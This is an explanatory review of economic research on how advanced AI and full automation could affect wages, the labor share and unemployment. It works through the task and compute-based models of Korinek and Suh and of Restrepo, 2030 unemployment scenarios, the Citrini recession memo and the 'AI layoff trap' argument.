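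Korinek and Suh break work into pieces much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, planning a lecture, preparing slides, understanding a student's question and noticing from students' faces that they are lost. Korinek and Suh treat these pieces as basic functions of the human brain that innovation does not change, and new jobs as new combinations of them. Prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI systems, consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer, judging it and perhaps trying again, all of which people could do long before AI systems existed.

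A machine with every basic human ability could do any new job as soon as someone thought of it. New jobs would still appear, but employers would have no reason to hire people for them unless people were cheaper than machines. Korinek told Transformer that displaced workers would then have "nothing to switch to".

Autor and colleagues found in their 2024 study that new job titles in the census index often reflect a specialization within existing work or a niche service that has grown, and seldom a new kind of human activity. A solar photovoltaic electrician is an electrician with extra training, and manicures existed long before "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000. Even aircraft design grew out of an older trade. Wilbur and Orville Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census.

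The argument also assumes that a machine that can do every part of a job can do the whole job, which is less certain. In a separate study of the telephone system, Feigenbaum and Gross asked why AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching, a task that looks simple and repetitive. Operators were central to almost everything else the company did, so it had to adapt its whole business to the new equipment before automation could begin. Replacing people can take decades even when a machine can do the task, and a general machine might face similar delays whenever its work depends on many other tasks.

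That delay could itself be a source of jobs. A new task needs expertise that few people have yet, and they can charge for it until others learn. Autor and colleagues found in 2026 that people in job titles added since 2000 earned about 5% more than similar workers in titles that existed by 1970. The premium was 1.6% for titles added from 1980 to 2000, and people in titles from the 1970s earned slightly less than the older group. This pattern fits expertise losing its value as it spreads, though the newest work might be inherently better paid. Expertise spreads over decades when people have to learn it from other people. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Transformer, describes AI as "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs". If AI systems learned a new task in months, the premium would vanish before most displaced workers had finished retraining.

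Whether the argument holds in practice therefore depends on how general machines become, how quickly they learn and what they cost to run.

### Services that people want from people

Some work might survive even if machines could do it well, because people care whether a human does it. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Tawil includes therapists among the roles likely to remain human for now, and a continuing preference for people is one of his reasons. Law and licensing also protect some professions, and robots are still hard to build.

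The growth of personal services suggests that richer societies want more human attention. "Tattooer" entered the census index in 1950, "Hypnotherapist" in 1980 and "Drama therapist" in 2018, and new technology did little to create any of these jobs. Autor and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of recent new work is not linked to technology. In a 2024 study, they attribute part of the growth in personal services to changes in the age structure of the population, which increased demand for some occupations. However, this growth happened when no machine could do the work, so it does not show that people would still pay for a therapist if software were equally good and almost free.

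Dial telephones replaced operators even though callers lost a personal service, which is an uncomfortable precedent for other jobs that provide one.

More direct evidence would come from offering people a choice between human and machine services of equal quality. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2024), by Alex Imas and Kristóf Madarász, examines a related motive, the desire for exclusivity. In its experiments, people would pay more for a good when the researchers barred others from getting it. If part of a good's value comes from its scarcity, machines that make everything abundant cannot supply that part, while an hour of a particular person's time stays scarce. Spending on human-made goods and services could therefore grow as people get richer. But the experiments do not establish that customers would pay for human labor as such, because a company can also make machine-made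 goods exclusive by limiting how many it sells.

New jobs might also pay poorly. Autor and colleagues found that new work linked to technology pays about 4% more than comparable existing work, while other new work pays only about 1% more. If anyone with patience and a pleasant manner can work as a paid companion, millions of displaced workers competing for those jobs would drive down the pay.

The number of such jobs also depends on who has money to spend. In the imaginary country of 1,000 adults, automation left 540 people without their $50,000 salaries and sent $97 million a year to the owners of the machines. Rehiring all 540 in personal services at their old pay would cost $27 million, or 28% of the owners' income. If every adult owned an equal share, each would have to spend $27,000 of a $97,000 income on other people's services, a large but imaginable share. If ten people owned everything,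 each would have to employ 54 people full time.

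## What happens to wages when machines can do every task

Wages in rich countries are high because labor is scarce compared with the things people work with. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, notes that this scarcity is fairly recent. Before the Industrial Revolution, the scarce input was land, and populations grew until pay barely kept people alive. Then machines multiplied much faster than workers, and pay rose to about twenty times that level. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all economically valuable work, could end labor's scarcity because companies could add machine workers as they now add other equipment.

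### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh rank the basic tasks that make up human work by complexity, measured as the computing capacity, or compute, that a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little compute, while walking over uneven ground takes a great deal, although people do it without thinking. As computers improve, an automation frontier moves up the ranking. Machines can do every task below it, and only people can do the tasks above it. Production needs all of the tasks, and plenty of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another.

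When the frontier advances, machines spread out over more tasks and workers crowd into fewer. Labor stays scarce as long as:

capital per worker > share of tasks automated ÷ share of tasks not automated

The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas to a case where the capital stock is fixed and tasks are very hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.2). One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker. With ten units of capital per worker, the threshold is 10/11, or 91% of tasks. Output per worker and the wage are both set to 1 at the start.

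| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

The wage rises almost sevenfold over the first four-fifths of the path, because machines are plentiful and output is limited by the work that only people can do. It then falls 85% as machines take over the next 9% of tasks, although output keeps growing. Beyond the threshold, the tasks that need people no longer keep everyone busy, so the other workers do automated tasks alongside machines. Employers then pay all workers what a machine would cost to do the automated tasks.

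Investment can postpone the fall in wages. With 100 units of capital per worker, labor would stay scarce until machines could do 99% of tasks. The path of wages therefore depends on whether people build capital faster than automation spreads to new tasks.

People can win this race forever if there is no hardest task and difficult tasks are common enough, which economists call a thick tail. Suppose machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. With the values that Korinek and Suh chose for saving, productivity and the like, there are three outcomes:

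- At up to 9% a year, wages grow twice as fast as automation proceeds. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year, wages grow by 2%.
- Between 9% and 18%, faster automation slows wage growth. At 12%, wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%. The paper gives a labor share that approaches 100% in this range, but its own growth rates imply that the share approaches zero.
- Above 18%, investment cannot keep up. Wages fall to the machine's level and stay there.

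The order of the outcomes is more reliable than these thresholds, which depend on the chosen values. Those values allow capital to grow by 18% a year in the long run, far faster than it has grown historically.

If there is a hardest human task, saving cannot protect wages in this model, because once machines can do that task too, every new machine competes with workers at everything they do. This is the exception that Caselli and Manning allowed for, in which robots are identical to people. Korinek and Suh take the possibility of a hardest task seriously because the brain's computing capacity is finite.

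### Four simulations

Korinek and Suh simulated four futures. Each starts with machines doing 61% of tasks and a labor share of 66%.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise with output, by roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
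| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year, while the wage, given the starting values, settles about 64% below its initial level. The lower wage leaves no one in the model poor, because a single representative household owns all the machines and collects their income. The wage would matter much more to people who own nothing.

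Wages recover in the fourth scenario because investment eventually makes labor scarce again for the remaining tasks, but workers would first have to live on collapsed wages for nine years.

If some workers can do harder tasks than others, their wages do not all fall at once. In an extension of the model, a worker's pay falls to the machine's level once machines can do the hardest task that person can do. The remaining workers earn more and more, but their share of all workers shrinks toward zero.

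How far wages would fall is less certain than whether they would fall. The economist Philip Trammell, in a forum post on full automation, calls Korinek and Suh's calculation of a low final wage "misguided", arguing that theory alone does not determine where the wage would settle. In his example, robots need equipment just as people do, and the wage depends on what a robot costs.

Suppose wages make up 60% of output and each worker uses $100,000 of equipment. Companies then learn to build robots that can fully replace a worker, and investors divide their money between robots and equipment. If a robot costs $300,000, Trammell's formula implies that each worker ends up with $200,000 of equipment and the wage rises by 32%. If a robot costs $50,000, equipment per worker falls to about $33,000 and the wage falls by 36%. If a robot costs $150,000, the wage doesn't change. The cheaper robots are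 relative to other equipment, the lower the wage.

Trammell adds that wages can fall even if machines never fully replace people. If machinery that runs without workers improves quickly while the tools people use do not, investors move their money out of the tools, and the wage in his example falls toward zero.

### Keeping some tasks for people

A society might keep some jobs for people even though machines could do them. Enough of these nostalgic jobs would have the same effect as a thick tail of hard tasks, so wages could keep rising after full automation became possible.

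Korinek and Suh also calculated how a government would limit automation if it cared only about wage growth. In the 20-year scenario, it would do nothing until year 14 and then hold automation below the pace technology allows. Wages would grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output would be small at first, but eventually the country would give up almost everything a fully automated economy could produce.

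Such limits might not hold. If machine judges were shown to be fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving cases to people. And if robots became indistinguishable from people, customers who wanted human service could not tell whether they were getting it.

### A wage tied to the price of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that machines can do any task if they have enough compute. Compute is limited but keeps growing, so it has to be divided among tasks.

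He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, growing food or advancing science, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. If only people did a bottleneck task, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until machines were worth using. Machines therefore end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

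A person who does a task frees the compute that would otherwise do it. For work that machines also do, this sets the wage:

wage = price of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

When machines can do every task, a worker's wage depends on the rental value of the compute needed to do the most demanding task that worker can do. If replacing an hour of a technician's work takes compute that rents for $30, the technician earns $30 an hour. In supplementary work that only people do, the wage is below the value of the compute that could replace them, since employers would otherwise automate the work. The wage is always above zero, but it cannot rise with the rest of the economy unless compute becomes more valuable.

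Restrepo applies the same rule to work that seems to need a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, never tires and is always available, and argues that enough compute can make up for whatever it lacks. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo, doubt that this works for athletes, because people watch sport for human struggle and achievement. But they note that the economy could grow without limit even if machines never replaced such workers. Labor's share of income might then vanish even if athletes kept their jobs.

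Restrepo's upper limit on the labor share compares the compute that people's work is worth with the total:

labor share ≤ human compute ÷ (machine compute + human compute)

Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. At the lower figure, 8 billion people together perform 8 × 10^25. If machines supply 10^27, the labor share is at most about 7%, and if they supply 10^30, it is below 0.01%. At the higher figure, these limits become 89% and 0.8%, so the share still approaches zero as machine capacity grows, but much later. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10^21, 80,000 times smaller than the lower figure for humanity. If capacity doubled every year, it would reach 10^27 in 20 years.

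The comparison with brains may be misleading, though, because software might do a job with far less compute than a brain uses. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) at once, using the most advanced models. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as roughly 145 to 750 million full-time employees. This is much closer to the size of the human workforce than the brain comparison suggests.

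Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the cost of replacing the technician fell that fast, the $30 wage would fall to about $2.30 after a year. But test questions are easier to automate than most jobs, and Restrepo assumes the compute needed for each task eventually stops falling.

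Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved 48% a year in 1994–2004 but only 8% a year in 2008–2013. They also cite a computer vision study in which people remained cheaper than machines for decades even if automation costs halved every year. By Epoch AI's figure, costs are falling far faster than that, so this objection is now weaker for office work than for tasks that depend on cameras and physical equipment.

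### Higher wages than when?

Restrepo also proves a more hopeful result, that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, they would earn the old wage, because in this model a small economy is as productive per person as a large one. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so their wage in the AGI economy must be at least as high as the old one.

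This comparison starts from an economy with no compute. Thompson and colleagues object that today's economy is already partly automated, so the theorem does not show that workers would gain from here on. In Korinek and Suh's model, for example, the wage in the table above starts and ends at 1, which satisfies Restrepo's guarantee, although it falls by 85% from its peak on the way.

The path of wages also depends on whether chips or software limit the speed of automation. If the software exists but chips are scarce, employers automate gradually, workers move to the remaining tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If chips are plentiful and software is the obstacle, firms automate each task as soon as a program can do it. The last people able to do some essential work earn a large premium, which they lose all at once when a program can do that work too. Total wages can then drop suddenly.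 They stay above the level of an economy without compute, but workers whose pay has fallen may be unable to afford mortgages based on their earlier salaries. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with chips holding back automation in some fields and software in others.

Automated research could raise wages again. In Restrepo's extended model, machines also do scientific work, and better technology makes all compute more productive, including the compute needed to do a worker's job. If compute grew by 20% a year and new ideas became harder to find at a moderate rate (a parameter value of 2), output would grow by 30% a year and wages by 10%, but labor's share of income would still approach zero. Korinek and Suh also find that automated research can raise wages after they collapse.

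### What comparative advantage guarantees

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) gives the fullest version of the comparative advantage argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Because compute is limited, using AI for one task means giving up the most valuable other use of that compute. In his example, a certain amount of compute can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while an appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. Using the compute for medicine would sacrifice $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the compute goes to engineering and the patient sees the human doctor.

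This explains why the doctor has a job but not why it would pay well. Suppose five human appointments are as good as one by AI. If more chips reduce the price of the compute for an AI appointment from $2,000 to $500, AI can provide the equivalent of a $200 human appointment for $100, and the doctor has to match that price. If the compute falls to $50, the doctor earns $10 per appointment. The doctor is employed in each case, and the pay follows Restrepo's rule.

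Smith argues that the price of compute would not fall, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for AI. In Restrepo's basic model, an extra unit of compute becomes less valuable as the supply grows, until its value levels off. The two views can be reconciled only if new technology and new wants raise the value of compute faster than new chips lower it. That is possible, but comparative advantage alone does not ensure it.

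Restrepo also explains why people and machines would not simply specialize in different tasks, as trading countries might. In trade between two countries, a very large partner makes both goods itself and sets their prices, and a growing stock of compute would come to play that role.

The forum essay *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them.

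### Land and energy

Comparative advantage helps people most when machines are short of something that people do not need, such as computer chips. In a 2026 repost of his essay, Smith stresses that his argument depends on a limit of this kind on AI. If companies could turn any amount of energy into AI, they might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford fuel or food. He thinks governments would prevent this, and he favors some limit on the land and energy that data centers use. He also notes that chip factories have become steadily more expensive while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that energy is not the main constraint so far.

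Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that land and energy will eventually win. If labor and capital both grow while land stays fixed, each worker has less land to work with and produces less. In his model:

change in the wage = (growth factor of labor and capital)^(−land's share of output)

If land receives 5% of income and machines multiply the effective amount of labor and capital by a million, the wage halves. Trammell considers this downward pressure on wages weak at present because natural resources receive only a small share of income. The example supports his view, since a doubling of productivity would cancel the loss.

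However, the same formula implies that land rents rise about 500,000-fold, so a worker's wage covers the rent on only a millionth as much land as before. General productivity growth does not change this because it raises rents as much as wages. Workers might be able to afford almost any software or gadget but not housing or farmed food. Better technology would help only if it reduced the land needed for housing and food.

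Scarce resources can also stop wages from rising in the thick-tail case. When Korinek and Suh assigned 10% of income to a fixed resource in their business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about ten years. Labor was no longer scarce after 25 years, even though there were always tasks that only people could do.

Without machines, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because the population shrinks and labor becomes scarce again. Barnett points out that machines remove this floor, since they can keep working for whatever it costs to power them. He expects faster innovation to hold wages up for a while, but thinks innovation must eventually slow, because even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years. He guesses, based on personal judgment rather than the model, that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and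 a two in three chance within 100.

Restrepo acknowledges that his guarantee for total wages fails if land or energy is scarce, because his imagined zone without AGI would have to compete for them. He expects AGI to expand the supply of both. He also shows that the sum of wages and income from land would still rise, but this helps only workers who own land.

### When falling wages reduce saving

In Korinek and Suh's model, investment supports wages as automation advances, and the household that saves also owns the machines. If most saving comes out of wages instead, a fall in wages can slow the investment that would have raised them again.

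*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) models this with people who live for two periods. The young do unskilled work and save half their pay, which they invest in machines and in their own skills. In old age they live on the returns. Machines replace young workers and make skilled older people more productive. Then machines suddenly become ten times as productive.

The wage of the young falls from 5.10 to 2.53, while output nearly triples from 18.1 to 51.9. The lifetime welfare of people who are already old and own machines and skills almost doubles. But the young save less, so the next generation has fewer machines and skills to work with. When the economy settles, the wage is 2.03 and total investment has fallen by 60%. Output is still 25% higher than at the start, but every later generation has 20% lower lifetime welfare. In the model, the government can prevent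 this by taking about a fifth of the machines from the old when the improvement arrives and paying the income from those machines to the young from then on.

In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015) model an economy in which programmers write code that produces goods together with ordinary capital, such as buildings and equipment, while other people provide personal services. At first, code becomes useless after one generation. Then an invention lets 70% of it survive. Demand for programmers initially rises, and wages go up by 7.6%. As old code accumulates, programmers have to compete with it. Wages end up 24.8% below their original level, and the labor share falls from 75% to 57.5%. People put part of their savings into owning old code, and the stock of ordinary capital falls by 65%. Later generations are 16.5% worse off, and national income is 4.2% lower than before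 the invention.

A higher saving rate reverses the loss of welfare. When the young save 85% of their income instead of 20%, national income ends up 16.8% higher and later generations are better off, though wages are still slightly lower. Losses are also less likely if code can easily replace other capital. Few people could save 85% of their pay, so this result shows that more saving helps but does not offer a practical remedy.

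Both models assume that parents leave their children nothing and that the young save the same fraction of their pay no matter how high interest rates rise. Benzell and colleagues acknowledge that the losses would not occur if families cared about their descendants as much as themselves, but they cite strong evidence that most families do not. Foreign investors attracted by high returns could also replace the missing savings, though the income from the machines they financed would leave the country.

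Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, found that in some cases small advances in robots leave later generations poorer while large ones make them richer. An International Monetary Fund working paper by Berg, Buffie and Zanna reaches a more optimistic conclusion about the long run. In its main model, real wages fall at first and eventually rise, though this can take generations.

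## How lost jobs turn into lasting unemployment

Most of the models in the previous section have no unemployment, because their workers accept any wage. In practice, many displaced people spend months or years out of work because pay falls slowly, finding a job takes time, and skills often lose their value in another occupation.

### Why displaced workers stay out of work

When demand for an occupation drops, employers could in principle keep everyone by paying less. Suppose 100 people do office work, and AI reduces the number that employers want at the current wage to 80. If a 10% lower wage makes employers want about 5% more people (an elasticity of demand of 0.5), this wage would keep all 100 in work:

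wage needed ÷ current wage = (80 ÷ 100)^(1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.64

Few employers cut pay by 36%. They usually reset it about once a year and rarely reduce it outright, so real pay may fall only as prices rise. If the wage is 20% lower after a year, employers want 89 people and the other 11 are out of work.

Unemployment also depends on how quickly people find jobs:

unemployment rate = monthly job-leaving rate ÷ (monthly job-leaving rate + monthly job-finding rate)

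Korinek and colleagues estimate that in normal times about 0.92% of employed Americans become unemployed each month and 23% of the unemployed find work. With these rates, the formula gives an unemployment rate of 3.8%. If the job-finding rate halved, unemployment would rise to 7.4% even if layoffs did not increase.

The same researchers measured how hard it is to change fields. They put management, professional, sales and office jobs in a cognitive group and all other jobs in a second group. Among unemployed people who found work, 19% of those from cognitive jobs moved to the other group, and 11% moved in the opposite direction. Multiplying the two odds cancels out differences in how fast each group hires:

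search discount = √((19 ÷ 81) × (11 ÷ 89)) ≈ 0.17

A month of searching in the other group is therefore worth about five days of searching in one's own. Among cognitive workers who found new jobs, 28% of sales and office workers left cognitive work, compared with 10% of managers and professionals.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek and colleagues add these obstacles to the task model and simulate the US economy until 2030. In the simulation, AI takes over tasks only in cognitive jobs, which make up 62% of all jobs. It also makes the economy larger, which raises demand for electricians, cooks and drivers, so cognitive workers have to move into jobs like these.

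Employers who need fewer cognitive workers first stop replacing those who quit (about 0.63% of cognitive workers a month in normal times), then lay off any remaining surplus. Fewer people quit when jobs are hard to find, so employers have to lay off more. Each year, the wage for cognitive work moves halfway toward the level that would employ everyone. Each month, the growing occupations advertise only some of the additional jobs they need to fill.

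The three scenarios differ in how fast AI spreads and in how much it disrupts work.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of all human work | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
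| New tasks for people per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Search discount | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Missing jobs that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The scenarios have no probabilities attached. The lower search discounts are assumptions, because AI has not yet displaced enough people for the discounts to be measured. In the extreme scenario, a month of searching in the other group is worth little more than a day.

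| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wage, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
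| Unemployment, cognitive workers (normally 2.9%) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, everyone (normally 3.8%) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, cognitive occupations lose about 13 jobs for every 100 people in the labor force and other occupations add about 5, leaving about 8 more people unemployed. Overall unemployment is higher than after the 2008 financial crisis, when the annual rate peaked just below 10%.

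Total pay hardly changes, because the smaller labor share applies to a larger economy:

labor income ÷ GDP without AI = 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60

Nearly all the gain goes to owners. If GDP without AI is 100, owners' income rises from 40 to about 73. The average wage is 9.7% higher, but only because about 8% fewer people earn a wage. Cognitive workers' total pay falls by 31%, while other workers' total pay rises by nearly the same amount of money. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' combined income.

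In a less favorable combination, AI is only as capable as in the substantial scenario but displaces people as it does in the extreme one, and investors are slow to add capital. GDP rises by 7.2%, labor income falls, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the GDP gain.

The speed at which pay adjusts decides whether the damage appears as joblessness or as low wages. The researchers reran the extreme scenario with different speeds:

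| How fast the cognitive wage adjusts | Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | Unemployment, cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| Half of the gap in one year | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| Half of the gap in about seven years | +2.8% | 24.0% |

Unemployment in the first row is below normal even though cognitive workers have lost more than two-fifths of their pay.

The unemployment in this model would be temporary if AI stopped taking over tasks, because people would eventually move and both groups would earn the same wage. But in the extreme scenario AI does slightly less than half of all cognitive work in 2030, and the researchers assume that it could eventually do the rest. More people would therefore keep losing their jobs while those who had lost theirs earlier were still looking for work.

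### What the scenarios leave out

The most important omission for displaced workers is robotics. In the extreme scenario, people who leave office work can move into manual and personal services, where pay has risen by a third. That higher pay also makes it more profitable to replace those workers with robots. If robots became capable enough, those occupations would shed workers too.

The model also makes the optimistic assumption that people who switch occupations immediately earn the full wage of their new one. In the past, displaced workers typically lost 10% to 20% of their earnings when they found new jobs. It also assumes that everyone without a job keeps looking for one, whereas most of the additional jobless people in the American robot study left the labor force. People who stop looking don't count as unemployed, so official unemployment could stay well below 17.9% with the same number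 of lost jobs.

One omission works in the other direction: Korinek and colleagues leave out improvements to machines that already work without people, which displace nobody.

The model also takes for granted that firms can sell whatever they produce. Layoffs therefore cannot reduce spending and cause further layoffs.

### The Citrini scenario

If GDP rises by a third while total pay stays the same, somebody other than workers has to buy the extra goods. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (CitriniResearch, February 22, 2026) describes what might happen if nobody did. The small investment research firm wrote it as a memo from June 2028 and labeled it a scenario, not a prediction.

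In the memo, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on better AI. The displaced workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and automate further to protect their profits. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its peak, and the labor share has fallen from 56% to 46% in four years. The memo uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches households.

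CitriniResearch expects spending to fall by a larger percentage than employment. It estimates that white-collar workers hold half of US jobs and account for about 75% of discretionary spending, so a 2% fall in their employment would cut that spending by 3–4%. Savings would hide the damage for two or three quarters. Lenders would then suffer too, because companies couldn't repay loans made on the assumption of steady software revenue, and $13 trillion of mortgages depend on borrowers keeping roughly the incomes they had.

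Share prices dipped that week, and Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay was partly responsible.

*2026 global intelligence crisis*, a reply from the trading firm Citadel Securities, argued that measured output cannot rise while total spending collapses, because GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. It added that a lasting contraction would require labor income to fall with no offsetting rise in investment, government transfers or foreign demand. This is a sound objection to "Ghost GDP", but it does not show that demand will be sufficient, because the accounting identity also holds in a depression, when output and spending are both low. The memo itself has GDP shrinking by 2027.

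In one of the memo's own examples, a company cuts its spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million its workers lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the other $15 million becomes profit or lower prices. The income still exists, so total demand falls only if the people who now receive it spend less of it than the workers did.

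Some of the losses the memo describes are also gains for consumers. For example, it describes commissions for home buyers' agents falling from 2.5–3% of the price to under 1%, which hurts the agents but leaves buyers with more to spend on other things. The economist Paul Krugman made this the main point of his reply in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. People hurt by AI will cut their spending, he wrote, but large productivity gains lower prices and raise real incomes elsewhere, so other people spend more. The only exception he saw was if the losers had heavy debts and had to cut their spending much more than the winners increased theirs, and he saw no evidence of that.

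The memo's argument about mortgages is a version of this exception, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. One character in the memo goes from a $180,000 salary to earning $45,000 as a driver, but still owes the same monthly mortgage payment. The people who gain are under no pressure to spend quickly. A sudden wave of layoffs among indebted professionals could therefore cause a recession even if the economy was on its way to becoming much richer.

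How far prices fall also depends on competition among AI companies. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, the economist Raghuram Rajan and Akhil Rajan compare two outcomes. If a few AI companies pull ahead, they can charge high prices, and most of the gain goes to their shareholders and small number of employees. If many companies offer similar systems, AI is cheap, the firms that use it can cut their own prices, and displaced workers' savings go further. The Rajans consider cheap AI more likely on current trends.

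If AI caused a slump, a central bank could still raise total spending by cutting interest rates, at least until they approached zero, because cheaper borrowing encourages investment and house purchases whatever the cause. That could keep shops and builders busy, though a product manager replaced by AI might still find no comparable work. CitriniResearch doubts that a central bank could help, since lower rates would not stop AI from doing a $180,000 job for $200 a month. This is a good reason to doubt that lower rates would restore that job, but it doesn't show that they would fail to raise total spending.

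### When each firm gains and all of them lose

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competition keeps firms from holding back on layoffs, even if they can see that the layoffs are destroying their own market. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole cost saving, but its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

Take ten identical firms that pay $100 for a task, which AI could do for $60. Displaced workers regain 30% of their lost pay elsewhere, and workers spend 80% of their income on these firms' products. For each replaced worker:

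- cost saving = $100 − $60 = $40
- sales lost by all firms together = 0.8 × 0.7 × $100 = $56
- sales lost by the firm that automates = $56 ÷ 10 = $5.60

Each firm gains $34.40 by replacing a worker, whatever the others do. When all ten do it, each saves $40 per task but loses $56 of sales, so each ends up $16 worse off. A monopolist would keep the worker because it would bear the whole $56 loss itself. An agreement among the ten firms to stop would not last, because each would profit from breaking it.

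Lower wages reduce the incentive to automate, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that wage cuts do not remove the problem unless pay falls almost to the cost of the machine. A universal payment would raise every firm's sales without changing what a firm saves by replacing one more worker, so firms would automate just as much. The remedy in the model is a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rivals lose, which is $50.40 in this example.

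The trap occurs only if AI is fairly expensive, costing more than $44 per task in the example. In the paper's own illustrative values, AI costs $30, workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and they regain 30% of lost pay. The saving is then $70 and the lost sales are $35, so the firms gain even if all of them automate. They still automate up to twice as much as would maximize their joint profit, because each additional task is harder to hand over to AI. But the extreme result, in which everyone would be better off with no automation, disappears as AI gets cheaper.

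Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas nevertheless conclude that better AI makes the problem worse. In their model, AI produces more per task but total spending stays tied to wages, so firms automate to take customers from one another. They acknowledge that customers then get more goods for each dollar, a benefit their measure of welfare does not count.

The baseline model also has a single industry, and its owners spend none of their profits there. In an extension, the problem disappears if owners spend a large enough share of their profits on the industry's products:

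share needed = sales lost per replaced worker ÷ cost saving

This is half with the paper's values, but 140% in the ten-firm example, which is impossible. The condition is easier to meet for a whole economy, because owners can buy anything, including new machines, and the money firms pay for AI is also someone's income. The trap is therefore most convincing for an industry or region that sells mainly to its own workers, or for a short period before owners spend their gains.

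The model can also be tested by tracking profits in industries where firms are laying people off. Cheaper production normally raises profits, so if profits fell across such an industry, that would be hard to explain without the model. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement is not yet large enough for this to show.

### Whether owners need workers as customers

The extreme scenario for 2030 shows roughly how much owners would have to spend. Suppose workers spend all their pay, owners consume 30% of their income, and there is no government or foreign trade. Without AI, out of a GDP of 100, workers buy 60, owners buy 12 and firms invest the other 28. With AI, workers still buy 60 and owners buy 22. For the whole GDP of 132 to be sold, firms have to invest about 51.

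The scenario calls for far more investment than that. The capital stock is normally worth about three and a half years of output, and in 2030 it is 56% larger than it would be without AI. Firms would have to add nearly two years' worth of output in machines, buildings and data centers, mostly within three and a half years. Such an economy would be short of savings rather than customers. Korinek and colleagues concede that they assume more investment than saving at historical rates would allow, and justify this by pointing out that world markets finance computing equipment. If capital responded only a third as strongly, the average wage would be 9.2% below its path without AI instead of 9.7% above it. The scenario's average wage is therefore probably too high.

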